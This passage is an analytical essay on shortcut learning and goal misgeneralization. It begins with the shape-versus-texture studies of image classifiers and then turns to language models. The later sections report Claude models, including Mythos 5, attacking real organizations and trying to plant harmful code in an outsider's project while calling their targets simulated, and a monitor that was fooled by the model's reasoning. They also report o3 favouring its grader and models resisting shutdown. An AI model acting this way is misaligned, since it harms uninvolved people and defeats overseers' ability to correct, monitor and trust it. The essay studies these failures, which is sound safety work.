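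Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a small network that learned to distinguish stars from moons. In training, stars appeared only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only in the other two corners. The moons were also smaller, so a network could sort the images by shape, by number of white pixels or by location. This network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers removed the link between location and category. Most people would sort by shape, but nothing in the training images favours shape over location. Geirhos and colleagues accept that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder". If someone had made the same images to teach a network to sort by location, this network would have learned the intended rule.

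The definition therefore works only once somebody has stated an intended solution. According to the same review, a good test must also meet this condition. White noise is very different from the photographs a network trained on, but it has no correct label, so the network cannot misclassify it.

Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, try to define shortcuts without mentioning anyone's intentions. They start from the true label of every image and compare two features at a time. For the stars and moons, they would take pairs of images that differ in location but not in shape, find how often the network gives both images the same answer, and subtract how often their true labels match. They would then do the same for pairs that differ in shape but not in location. The feature with the lower result is a shortcut relative to the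 other. A network that goes by location scores −1 for location and +1 for shape, the largest possible gap. If the true labels had been the corners instead of the shapes, both results would be 0 and there would be no shortcut, so the definition still depends on the designers' intentions, which determine the labels.

Li and colleagues also prove that if some feature matches the true labels perfectly, any network that is sometimes right and sometimes wrong has a shortcut relative to that feature. The network's own answers will usually qualify as the shortcut, so having a shortcut in this sense means little more than making mistakes. Treating those answers as a shortcut is like attributing to an agent the goal of doing whatever it did.

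Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, instead use statistics to distinguish a "core" feature from a "shortcut" feature. The core feature predicts the training labels more reliably, while the shortcut feature is easier for a network to extract. They measure how much more the network relies on the shortcut feature than the best possible statistical classifier would. Some reliance on it can be correct, because the best classifier may use both features. This measure doesn't depend on what a designer intended, but a researcher still has to name the two features. It also wouldn't have identified the coin as the core feature in CoinRun, where the coin and the right-hand end predicted reward equally well in training.

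### A cat with elephant skin

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the texture of another, to make 1,280 "cue-conflict" images from 160 pictures of objects and 48 textures. One example is a cat with the skin of an elephant.

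Four networks and ten people assigned the images to 16 everyday categories. The people saw each image for a fraction of a second and then clicked on an icon. The researchers counted only the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. Of these answers, the share that matched the texture was 82.8 per cent for VGG-16, 77.9 per cent for ResNet-50, 68.8 per cent for GoogLeNet and 57.1 per cent for AlexNet. People's answers matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. Another group of people still showed a substantial preference for shape after the researchers told them to ignore it.

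To test whether the preference for texture was built into the networks, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures classified by shape 81 per cent of the time, compared with 22 per cent for the ordinary version, so the training images were at least partly responsible for the preference. Training on ordinary photographs does little to make a network learn more than local detail, because local detail is often enough to classify them. Even a network that could combine information only within patches of 9 by 9 pixels ranked the correct ImageNet category in its top five 70 per cent of the time.

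An image of a cat with elephant skin has no correct label in ImageNet, and the researchers told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. When a network answers "elephant", it looks like a mistake because people say "cat", but a customs service that wanted a network to identify animal hides would prefer "elephant".

### How much of the picture carries each cue

Style transfer spreads the texture over the whole picture, while the shape occupies only part of it. Wolff and Wolff (2022), in *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, suspected that this imbalance affected the result. They first trained networks on artificial images that combined colours, shapes and textures of different sizes. The networks tended to prefer whichever feature covered more pixels. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the networks' preferences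 also switched.

They then returned to the cue-conflict images from 2018, altered them, and tested an ordinary ResNet-50 on them without changing the network.

| Test images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Images where the answer matched either cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 78.6% | 65.8% |
| Object cut out and placed on a landscape | 55.2% | 44.8% | 58.8% |
| Object cut out on plain white | 66.3% | 33.7% | 66.3% |
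| On white, at half size | 87.7% | 12.3% | 57.1% |
| On white, at quarter size | 89.1% | 10.9% | 42.7% |

Shrinking the object favours shape because halving its width leaves half the length of outline but only a quarter of the textured area.

The same trained network thus receives opposite verdicts. "Prefers texture" omits how much of each cue is in the picture, and the network's preference reverses within the range that Wolff and Wolff tried. But their result doesn't establish that the network really prefers shape. A white background removes texture, but it also gives the object an unusually clear outline. The landscape background is a fairer test, and there the preference for shape is slight. It is also unclear what would count as equal amounts of shape and texture, since texture fills an area and an outline is a line.

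The 2018 experiment included a similar control, with textures cropped to the silhouettes of objects on a white background. The networks still leaned towards texture, although less strongly. Wolff and Wolff attribute the difference to the contours inside an object, such as the edge of a cat's ear against its head, which style transfer keeps and a silhouette loses. If they are right, the verdict also depends on whether inner contours count as part of an object's shape.

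The size of a cue also affects what a network learns in training. Hermann and colleagues trained a network on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours both helped to predict the label. When the circle was larger, the network relied too much on its colour, even if the square's colour was the more reliable predictor. In the maze with the yellow gem, the two cues were also unequally visible, since the line often vanished from the agent's view.

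### Removing one feature at a time

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) raises further objections to the cue-conflict test. The transferred textures include colours and pieces of contour, and the icons on the answer screen were silhouettes, which may have encouraged people to answer by shape. The paper also argues that a network may follow the more conspicuous cue when cues conflict without depending on it in ordinary pictures.

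They therefore weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used 800 photographs in 16 categories, mostly ones that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence. To disrupt global shape, they cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid of tiles and shuffled them. A 6-by-6 grid disrupted local shape, the form of an object's parts. They weakened texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but mostly keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to grey. Twenty people took the same test, choosing from written category names instead of icons.

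| Share of original accuracy kept | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

CLIP is a vision transformer, a network that compares patches from all over a picture, and it was trained to match pictures to their captions. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not inherently biased towards texture and rely mainly on local shape, although better training greatly reduces this reliance. By this measure, people also rely most on local shape, so the sharp contrast between people and networks reported in 2018 becomes a difference of degree.

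The conclusion depends on counting local shape as shape. The 2018 hypothesis was that textures matter more than *global* shapes, and the ResNet50 with basic training did lose slightly more accuracy without texture (20.5 per cent) than without global shape (16.8 per cent). The 2018 definition of texture also allowed for small shapes, because it required only that a region's statistics be the same throughout. Under that definition one bottle has a shape but a crowd of bottles is a texture, so the 2018 team counts as texture some of what the other team counts as local shape.

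The dispute is partly empirical, however. Shuffling an image's 36 tiles preserves the statistics within each tile, so a network that only counted small patches of fur or skin should have lost little accuracy. The ResNet50 kept only 28 per cent of its accuracy. Either it needed forms larger than those patches, or the artificial edges between the tiles interfered with its classifications. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may introduce such artefacts.

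The shuffling also removed more shape than the filter removed texture. On the paper's own measures, where an untouched picture scores 1, shuffling 36 tiles reduced shape to 0.18, while the filter reduced texture only to 0.52. A network that used both features equally might well lose more accuracy from the shuffling.

The same team also trained ResNet50s on medical and satellite images. The medical models generally depended more on colour, and the satellite models more on texture. A ploughed field or a housing estate has a characteristic texture but no standard outline, so the designers of a land-use classifier probably want it to use texture, even though relying on texture is a shortcut in other tasks.

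### Parts and whole objects

The ResNet-50 trained on repainted photographs had learned to resist changes of texture. In *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, Wen, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether it had also learned to use the overall shape. They showed networks three pictures, an original and two versions that kept its local detail but scrambled the arrangement. They took a network's choice to be the picture whose internal summary differed most from the other two. The ordinary ResNet-50 picked out the original 69.4 per cent of the time, the one trained on repainted photographs 52.6 per cent, and people 85.5 per cent.

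The retrained network looks much more shape-based than the ordinary one on the cue-conflict test, but less shape-based on the test by Wen and colleagues. They think the retrained network relied on robust local details, such as the eye of an owl. However, their test examines a network's internal summaries rather than its answers, and those summaries could reflect that an object was scrambled without this affecting how the network names it.

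*Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) avoids that difficulty by using the networks' answers. The test uses generated pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which form, for example, a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it names both pictures correctly, which random guessing among the nine categories would achieve about once in 81 attempts. Training on repainted photographs raised networks' preference for shape in the cue-conflict test but made little or no difference to this score. Two vision transformers with almost the same accuracy on ImageNet scored 23.6 and 77.8 per cent. Both tests are about "shape", but a network does well on the cue-conflict test by resisting a foreign texture and on the anagram test by using the arrangement of an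 object's parts.

### Leaky cues and ratio scores

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, re-examined the 2018 images and found many of them hard to recognize. In one, the texture of an elephant obscures the shape of a keyboard. They asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures. The two cues were also not fully separate, since networks' success at naming the textures was partly related to their success at recognizing pure shapes.

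They also criticize the score. A network that names the shape in 8 per cent of images and the texture in 2 per cent counts as 80 per cent shape-biased, and so does one that names the shape in 80 per cent and the texture in 20 per cent, although it recognizes ten times as much. A rise in "shape bias" may therefore mean only that the network has become worse at recognizing textures.

Limiting the permitted answers also distorts the results. If a network's first three guesses are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and the scorer accepts only cats and dogs, the network's answer is recorded as "cat". When Kim and colleagues allowed every ImageNet category, convolutional networks named the shape in an average of 4 per cent of the 2018 images and the texture in 21 per cent. Most of their answers matched neither.

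Their replacement, REFINED-BIAS, shows shape and texture separately. It has 6,000 images in 20 categories, ten that people recognize mainly by shape, such as clocks and hourglasses, and ten mainly by texture, such as strawberries and brain coral. Texture here means a pattern that repeats in patches of various sizes, and shape means geometric structure that doesn't repeat, whether in the whole object or its parts. The score for an image is 1 divided by the position of the right category in the network's list of guesses, so a correct second guess scores 0.5. The score for each cue is the average over its images, and the texture preference is the texture score divided by the sum of both scores.

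The ordinary ResNet-50 has a texture preference of 0.49 on the new images, compared with 0.77 on the old ones. On the old images, adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny changes designed to mislead it, seemed to shift networks strongly towards shape. On the new ones, it had no significant effect on their preference and didn't improve their separate scores for using either cue. Doshi and colleagues independently found that adversarial training raised the old shape bias but not their own score, which is based on the visual anagrams.

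The preference score compares how well a network recognizes clocks by shape with how well it recognizes strawberries by texture, so a score of 0.49 does not necessarily mean that the network is balanced. Harder textures would lower the score. Kim and colleagues sensibly chose categories that both people and networks could recognize, but the balance therefore partly reflects their selection. They also validated the benchmark by checking that it gave the results they expected from each training method, which is weaker evidence than a test whose result could have surprised them.

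### Matching the damage

Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, return to weakening one feature at a time and try to make the resulting losses in accuracy comparable. Shuffling an image's tiles may reduce a network's accuracy more because the network relies on shape, or because shuffling destroys more of the information that distinguishes a cat from a dog. The researchers therefore wanted to compare images that had lost equal amounts of this information.

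They describe each picture by a long list of numbers, which record how much detail of various sizes and directions it has in each of 21 regions. A standard statistical method then finds the combinations of these numbers that best separate the 16 categories of undamaged pictures. In the resulting space, they divide the spread between categories by the spread within them to get a ratio J. The damage done by an alteration is

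SDI = 1 − J(altered pictures) / J(original pictures)

SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. If J falls from 4 to 1, for example, the index is 0.75.

Jiang and colleagues blurred pictures to weaken texture and bent them along a grid to weaken shape, each at many strengths. They compared blurred and bent pictures with similar index values. All five convolutional networks were less accurate on the blurred pictures than on the bent ones, so the researchers conclude that these networks rely more on texture than on shape.

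Matching the damage can't be the whole reason for the reversal, because the researchers also changed how they altered the pictures. They bent them instead of shuffling tiles, and used a simple blur instead of the filter that keeps strong edges. In a preliminary comparison before matching, with each alteration at one fixed strength, four of the five networks already lost more accuracy from blurring, while EfficientNet lost more from bending. ResNet50 kept 64 per cent after blurring and 72 per cent after bending. Putting the shuffled and filtered pictures of 2025 on the new scale would show how much of the reversal comes from the matching.

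Using a blur to remove texture also favours the verdict that networks rely on texture, because blurring softens the fine edges of eyes, ears and wheels along with fur and skin. Burgert and colleagues found that a blur of the same strength preserved only 0.66 of the shape in a picture, compared with 0.80 for their filter. Bending moves contours but leaves them connected, so an eye may remain recognizable. If networks depend mainly on the form of small parts, blurring may well hurt them more than bending, and one team would attribute to texture a loss that the other would attribute to local shape.

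Choosing a common scale for blurring and bending means choosing how to describe the pictures. Suppose a network keeps 90 per cent of its accuracy after mild blurring or mild bending, and 60 per cent after strong blurring or strong bending. If the scale is based mainly on outlines, blurring counts as little damage, so a strong blur is equivalent to a mild bend. The network then keeps 60 per cent of its accuracy after the blur and 90 per cent after the bend, and appears to rely on texture. If the scale is based mainly on fine grain, a mild blur is equivalent to a strong bend, and the same network appears to rely on shape.

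Jiang and colleagues include both coarse and fine detail in their scale, and other ways of measuring the distance between categories gave broadly similar trends. But they say their conclusion depends on the chosen image features, as well as on the alterations, networks and pictures. Their scale is better than no scale, because anyone who compares unmatched alterations also assumes, without checking, that the alterations do equal damage.

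The network's losses could also be compared with people's. In the 2025 experiment, people lost about 24 per cent of their accuracy from shuffling 36 tiles and 2 per cent from the texture filter. The ResNet50 with basic training lost 72 and 20 per cent, or about three and ten times as much, respectively. By that rough standard, the network is unusually dependent on texture, even though it lost more accuracy from the shuffling. Dividing by a loss as small as 2 per cent is unreliable, so this comparison doesn't settle the matter, but it shows how easily another reasonable scale can change the verdict.

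### Winning a conflict and needing a cue

Many of these results are compatible because some tests set shape against texture and others removed texture. Imagine a network that adds up evidence, giving 2 points for a cat's shape and 3 for its fur. A cat with elephant skin gets 2 points for "cat" and 3 for "elephant", so the network classifies it as an elephant. If every category works this way, the network follows texture in every conflict. But if someone removes the fur from an ordinary picture of a cat, "cat" still has 2 points and no other category has any, so the network still classifies the picture correctly. A network can therefore follow texture in most conflicts, as in 2018, and keep 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture, as in 2025.

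Some researchers now word their results accordingly. *The Shape of Events* (2026) reports that a new training method shifted a network's answers to cue-conflict images towards shape, but describes the shift as a change of preference rather than a strict reduction in the network's reliance on texture.

| Study | What counted as shape | What the test did | Result for an ordinary ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
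| Geirhos and colleagues | Contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form | Set shape against texture | Texture wins |
| Wolff and Wolff | The same contours, without a textured background | Set shape against texture | Shape wins |
| Burgert and colleagues | Contours and arrangement, in the whole object and its parts | Weakened each feature | Needs local shape most |
| Kim and colleagues | Geometric structure that doesn't repeat | Showed each cue alone | Uses both about equally |
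| Jiang and colleagues | Spatial structure that bending disrupts | Weakened each feature by a matched amount | Needs texture more |

The 2025 and July 2026 studies both measure how much accuracy depends on each feature, and they reach opposite conclusions. Their measurements are compatible, because a ResNet50 can lose more accuracy from shuffled tiles than from a filter that keeps edges, and also more from blurring than from bending. The teams disagree when they generalize from these alterations to "shape" and "texture". Part of that disagreement is only about labels, since no further test of the network will show whether an eye is a shape or part of a texture.

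### From cues to goals

The difference between preferring a cue and needing it also applies to agents. In CoinRun, moving the coin is a conflict test, and making it invisible is a suppression test. Shah and colleagues ran both, and together the results are good evidence that the coin had little influence on their agent. Either result alone would be weaker evidence, because an agent might go to the end whenever the two cues conflict but still use the coin when they don't.

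As with image classifiers, the ratio between an agent's two choices doesn't show how often it makes either one. An agent that takes the gem in 8 of 100 mazes, takes the line in 2 and gets lost in the rest has the same ratio as one that takes the gem in 80 and the line in 20. Only the second agent is competent enough for its choices to reveal much about a goal.

The difficulty of defining "shape" matters less in games, where an experimenter can move the coin without moving the wall. An experimenter can't adjust texture alone in a photograph, because every alteration that weakens texture also changes some contours. An evaluator who wants to vary "the cup" or "the pedestrian" for an agent that acts on camera images may face the same difficulty.

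A classifier's mistakes are also weaker evidence of a wrong goal. It gives one answer per picture, and that answer doesn't affect the next picture, so it has no chance to steer towards an outcome or get around an obstacle. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcut learning as a failure to generalize "in the intended direction", which sounds like goal misgeneralization, but their category is much broader. It includes a program that paused Tetris forever to avoid losing, a failure caused by the reward.

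Even for an agent, a cue-conflict test shows only which cue controls the choice. Like the mouse that runs to a yellow sponge, the agent may want what the cue usually marks and mistake this object for it, or it may want anything that has the cue.

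## Language models: whose description of the situation counts

A language model learns much of its situation from words. People can tell it that a test is only a game, that a person is imaginary or that one instruction matters more than another, and any of this may be false or unclear. An evaluator therefore has to compare what people told the model with what was true before reporting what the model did. The model often writes its own account too, which can mislead the evaluator.

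### What the labellers would have rewarded

OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a language model released in 2022, to be helpful, truthful and harmless, using people's comparisons of its answers. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues suspect that its training included few harmful questions. If so, "give an informative answer" and "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful" would have received almost the same ratings, and the advice would be a case of goal misgeneralization.

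But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. If the labellers would have preferred the advice to a refusal, the model did what its feedback rewarded, and the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that some labellers had preferred the harmful answers to such questions and others had not. In that case, neither verdict fits well.

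Further tests of the model can't decide between the two verdicts, because the verdicts depend on what the labellers would have done. Someone could give the same labellers their old instructions and ask them to compare the advice with a refusal. But that wouldn't settle which standard expresses the intended goal, because the standard changed between training and testing. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) had labellers put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation of InstructGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*).

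Shah and colleagues give a clearer example, in which the prompt contains both a rule and some examples. They asked Gopher, a DeepMind model, to work out sums such as x + y − 3 by asking the user for any unknown values. The rule was to give the answer once it knew all the values, and the examples were ten sample dialogues, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher coped with one or three unknowns, but when there were none it asked needless questions such as "What's 6?" Shah and colleagues attribute to Gopher the goal of asking at least one question before answering. That goal fits all ten dialogues, so an evaluator who looked only at those might think the behaviour reasonable, even though it is an error under the written rule.

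### Outer and inner misalignment

Researchers often call faulty feedback "outer" misalignment and goal misgeneralization "inner" misalignment. In a 2023 post, *Categorizing failures as "outer" or "inner" misalignment is often confused*, Rohin Shah argued that people use these labels in several incompatible ways. Some ask whether the training objective would reward the bad behaviour. Others ask whether the feedback the system actually received was wrong, and others ask which part of the design caused the failure.

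In a hypothetical case from Shah and colleagues, the verdict depends on how the training objective is described. A programming assistant learns from people who compare the software changes it proposes and merge the good ones. It learns to pursue clicks on the "merge" button, and eventually steals money to bribe people to click. The failure is inner if the feedback was good, meaning that every comparison in training was correct, but outer if the objective is "people click merge", because bribery satisfies that objective perfectly.

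Unlike CoinRun's reward code, human feedback covers only the cases people have judged. To say how the objective would score bribery, an evaluator has to imagine a rater and decide whether that rater knows about the bribe and whether they have taken it. These choices can change the label from outer to inner misalignment even if the system's behavior and the feedback it received stay the same. An evaluator can avoid the problem by reporting which cases people rated, how they rated them, and what the system did in new cases.

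### Tests that reached real systems

In 2026, several language models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player tries to obtain a hidden piece of text, the "flag", from a practice target. Anthropic examined four incidents involving its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The prompts stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

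The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident in July with one of the same models, Claude Mythos 5. AISI had deliberately connected the test to the internet, and its prompt described a contest, not a simulation. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious run, it tried to get harmful code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test.

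| Model | What the prompt stated | What was true | What the model's written reasoning mostly stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, in Anthropic's test | No internet access | It had reached the real internet | The internet was simulated |
| An internal research model | No internet access | It had reached unrelated organizations | The internet was a complete replica |
| Opus 4.7 | No internet access | It had found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target | The company was real but part of the exercise |
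| An early version of Opus 4.6 | No internet access | It had reached an unrelated organization | The machines belonged to the exercise |
| Mythos 5, in AISI's test | A capture-the-flag contest | The maintainer was a real outsider | The maintainer was a simulated persona |

Anthropic changed its verdict on the first three incidents within six weeks. When it disclosed them in July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it regarded them as closer to operational failures. Claude kept calling the internet a simulation, so it seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. By September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased and its conduct misaligned. The models' actions were the same in both accounts, but Anthropic now described their beliefs differently. It concedes that it should not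 have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

### What the replays changed

Both organizations replayed the incidents to test what had caused the models' actions. In a replay, an investigator takes the record up to a chosen moment, edits some of the text and lets the model continue. Another model usually simulates the outside world's responses, so no real people can be harmed.

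Anthropic replayed Mythos 5 from just before it committed to its harmful plan. With added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11 per cent to 88 per cent. But it acted outside the test environment about 45 per cent of the time, with or without those signs. This is evidence against the explanation that Mythos 5 was trying to solve the exercise without harming anyone and was mistaken about what was real, because such a model should have become more cautious as it became less sure that the target was fake.

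However, when Anthropic inserted a line explicitly stating that the system was on the public internet and not a replica, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route. In 22 per cent of these replays, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

Opus 4.7 responded instead to information about whether access was permitted. It had already recognized that the company was real, and a record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed how often it acted against the company's systems (67 per cent of replays with the record, 69 per cent without it). A notice that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23 per cent, mostly for reading data, and a firm prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. If the investigators had varied only the evidence that the company was real, they might have concluded that information didn't influence Opus 4.7.

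In the original run, the internal research model stopped its attack after recognizing a real company's name, but in replays from that point it stopped within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It never stopped when the name was fictitious, and it always stopped when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real. In replays from shortly after its assigned target had shut down, the model gave up every time if the instructions let it abandon a broken task without penalty. The original instructions had not offered that option, so part of the explanation for its conduct is that it had an impossible task and no approved way to stop.

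In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI edited the notes Mythos 5 had written to itself for continuing a long task. They replaced misleading words, such as "personas" with "people", then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainers were not authorized targets. After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, if asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16, it continued in all 25 replays. After they added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

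Those 16 clarifications had less effect than Anthropic's single line, though they seem much stronger. This may be partly because of where they appeared. Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch. The model stopped in 90 per cent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier. AISI's clarifications were scattered through long notes that the model read at the start of a replay of up to 50 turns. The two investigations also used different tasks, and AISI counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

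The result also depends on which question the evaluator asks. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked whether continuing would harm real people, six of the seven models in their main comparison often said yes and attacked anyway. When they asked whether the maintainer was real, only three showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

### Why the assessors still blamed the models

If a model sincerely believes that everything around it is simulated, an attack by that model may be no worse than firing at a target in a video game. The assessors rejected this defence because they thought the models had reached the belief by biased reasoning and had been reckless to act on it.

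Anthropic's main evidence of bias comes from showing separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation. The copies judged 79 per cent of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the incident Mythos 5 had clearly interpreted evidence that way for only 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison probably exaggerates the bias, because the original model had read a prompt stating that it had no internet access, and the copies saw none of the earlier context. Someone who trusted the prompt would have had reason to interpret a realistic website as a good imitation. A fairer comparison would give the copies the prompt along with each piece of evidence.

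This doesn't excuse Mythos 5 in AISI's test, where the prompt had not ruled out internet access. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, all favouring the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90 per cent of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a file showing that the maintainer used an AI coding assistant, which is common among real programmers. Some answers cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although Mythos 5 came out in June 2026. As its attack went on, Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often, but in 18 of 25 runs a model acting as judge found that new evidence pointed the other way.

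The charge of recklessness depends less on what the model believed. In Anthropic's incident, Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether the internet was real, although its plan led it to search for money and use other people's passwords. Opus 4.7 knew that its target was real and hardly considered whether it had permission. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. By that definition, a sincere but careless belief doesn't excuse an attack on outsiders.

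Anthropic also looked for hidden doubts with a tool that translates a network's internal activity into text. The tool gave a "this is real" signal for 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly called its surroundings simulated. Anthropic considers this weak evidence because the tool can invent things.

The model's own description also affected an automated monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions. It had concluded from the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at risk, which was much the same mistake Anthropic made in July. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent.

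Goal misgeneralization is a narrower verdict than misalignment, and the incidents don't clearly establish it. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, where "finish the task" and "finish the task without harming anyone real" often call for the same actions. A model that learned the first goal would do well in training but could then harm people on the real internet, which would be goal misgeneralization. But some training tasks were faulty and had no proper solution, and in about 0.025 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes the model excused reckless or dishonest acts by calling the environment simulated. If training rewarded any of those acts, the feedback was partly at fault, as it may have been for InstructGPT. Anthropic could not identify a single cause, but it found that the behaviour became less common as training continued, which suggests that the feedback did not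 consistently encourage it.

The verdict also depends on the model's capabilities, because Shah and colleagues require it to be capable of the intended goal. The internal research model couldn't get the flag from its target once the target had shut down, so it lacked the capability if that was the goal. But if the designers wanted it to pursue the flag within bounds and stop when it couldn't continue, the replays with an approved exit show that it was capable.

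### Teaching a model what its grader wants

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, 2026) changed what models believed about the people and programs judging them, rather than editing a record that a model reads during one task. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether reinforcement learning makes a model try to please its grader, the person or program that scores its answers in training.

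In ordinary training, an answer that satisfies the user usually also satisfies the grader, so a high score doesn't show which of them the model is trying to please. Højmark and colleagues taught models that the grader wanted one thing and the users or developers wanted another. In a made-up example, a model learns that its grader favours long answers and its users favour short ones. Its answer to a new question can then show which goal it is pursuing. The question doesn't have to be changed, because the two goals conflict only in what the model believes the grader and users want.

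They ran this test on versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Because all the versions came from the same run, this is better evidence that training caused the change than a comparison of unrelated models. But the test works only if each version has learned both beliefs equally well. If later versions had learned the belief about the grader more thoroughly, they might side with it more often without placing more weight on reward. The result is also weak evidence of how often a model with safety training would do the same.

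### An instruction to allow shutdown

A 2025 dispute about shutdown depended on the wording of one instruction. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, gave language models a series of simple maths problems. It warned them in the prompt that their machine might shut down before they finished, and asked them to allow it. In an early set of 100 runs, o3 prevented the shutdown seven times. It did so more often when the prompt omitted that request. Many readers took this as a sign of self-preservation.

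Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, proposed a simpler explanation in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The models had been told both to complete the problems and to allow a shutdown that would stop them from doing so, and the prompt didn't make clear which instruction took priority. When the researchers specified that allowing shutdown came first, even if it left problems unfinished, the resistance disappeared in the models they tested, including o3. A model trying to preserve itself would have had as much reason to resist under the clearer wording, so the original behaviour fits a goal of finishing the task better than a goal of staying running.

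Palisade's researchers replied with further experiments in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2025). They made the instruction clearer and more emphatic and tested more models. Some still resisted, in up to 97 per cent of runs. The rates depended on how clearly the prompt gave the instruction, whether it suggested that the model's survival was at stake, and where the instruction appeared. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put standing instructions.

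Both sides may be right about different claims. Ambiguity is a good explanation for o3's behaviour under the original wording, but it can't explain why a model would resist after reading that shutdown takes priority. Such a model has disobeyed, but it may be trying to finish its maths problems rather than to survive. Researchers could distinguish between these goals by threatening to shut the model down after it has finished all its work, when a model whose only goal was to finish would have no reason to resist.

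### The warning from ape-language research

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Lessons from a Chimp* that researchers too readily attribute human motives to language models. They compare research on scheming, a model's covert and strategic pursuit of goals its developers did not intend, to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. Herbert Terrace, who taught signs to a chimpanzee called Nim, at first thought Nim was making sentences. After studying film of the lessons, he concluded that Nim was largely responding to prompts from the teachers.

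The paper argues that AI researchers are repeating several of the old mistakes. They rely on striking anecdotes, describe behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires without a theory of what those terms mean, and often leave out control conditions. If a prompt urges a model to achieve its goal at any cost and the model then deceives someone, it may only be doing what the prompt suggests. In the shutdown dispute, one added sentence undermined the most dramatic interpretation, which shows the value of a control.

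The 2026 investigations answer part of this criticism. Järviniemi and colleagues, who worked at AISI as Summerfield and colleagues did, ran 225 replays for each of ten models and varied the information step by step. They describe Mythos 5's behaviour as "motivated reasoning", the kind of psychological term the earlier paper warns against. But the term implies a testable prediction, that errors will favour continuing the task, and all 15 kinds of error did. By Dennett's standard, that is a good reason to use the term, and using it doesn't require supposing that Mythos 5 feels a wish to continue.

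They also acknowledge that they relied heavily on the model's own reasoning and answers, which are hard to verify, but say they could not have understood the incident without them. The warning about over-attribution applies equally to accusations and to excuses, such as the one Anthropic made for Claude in July.

### When the model suspects a test

A replay can show whether a piece of information affects what a model does next, so it can distinguish a model that attacks because it thinks it has permission from one that would attack anyway. It is less useful for predicting how often a model would begin to misbehave, because the model starts with a record of harmful steps already taken and may continue in the same way. A replay also can't show what the designers intended, or what a model would do if it were sure that nobody was testing it.

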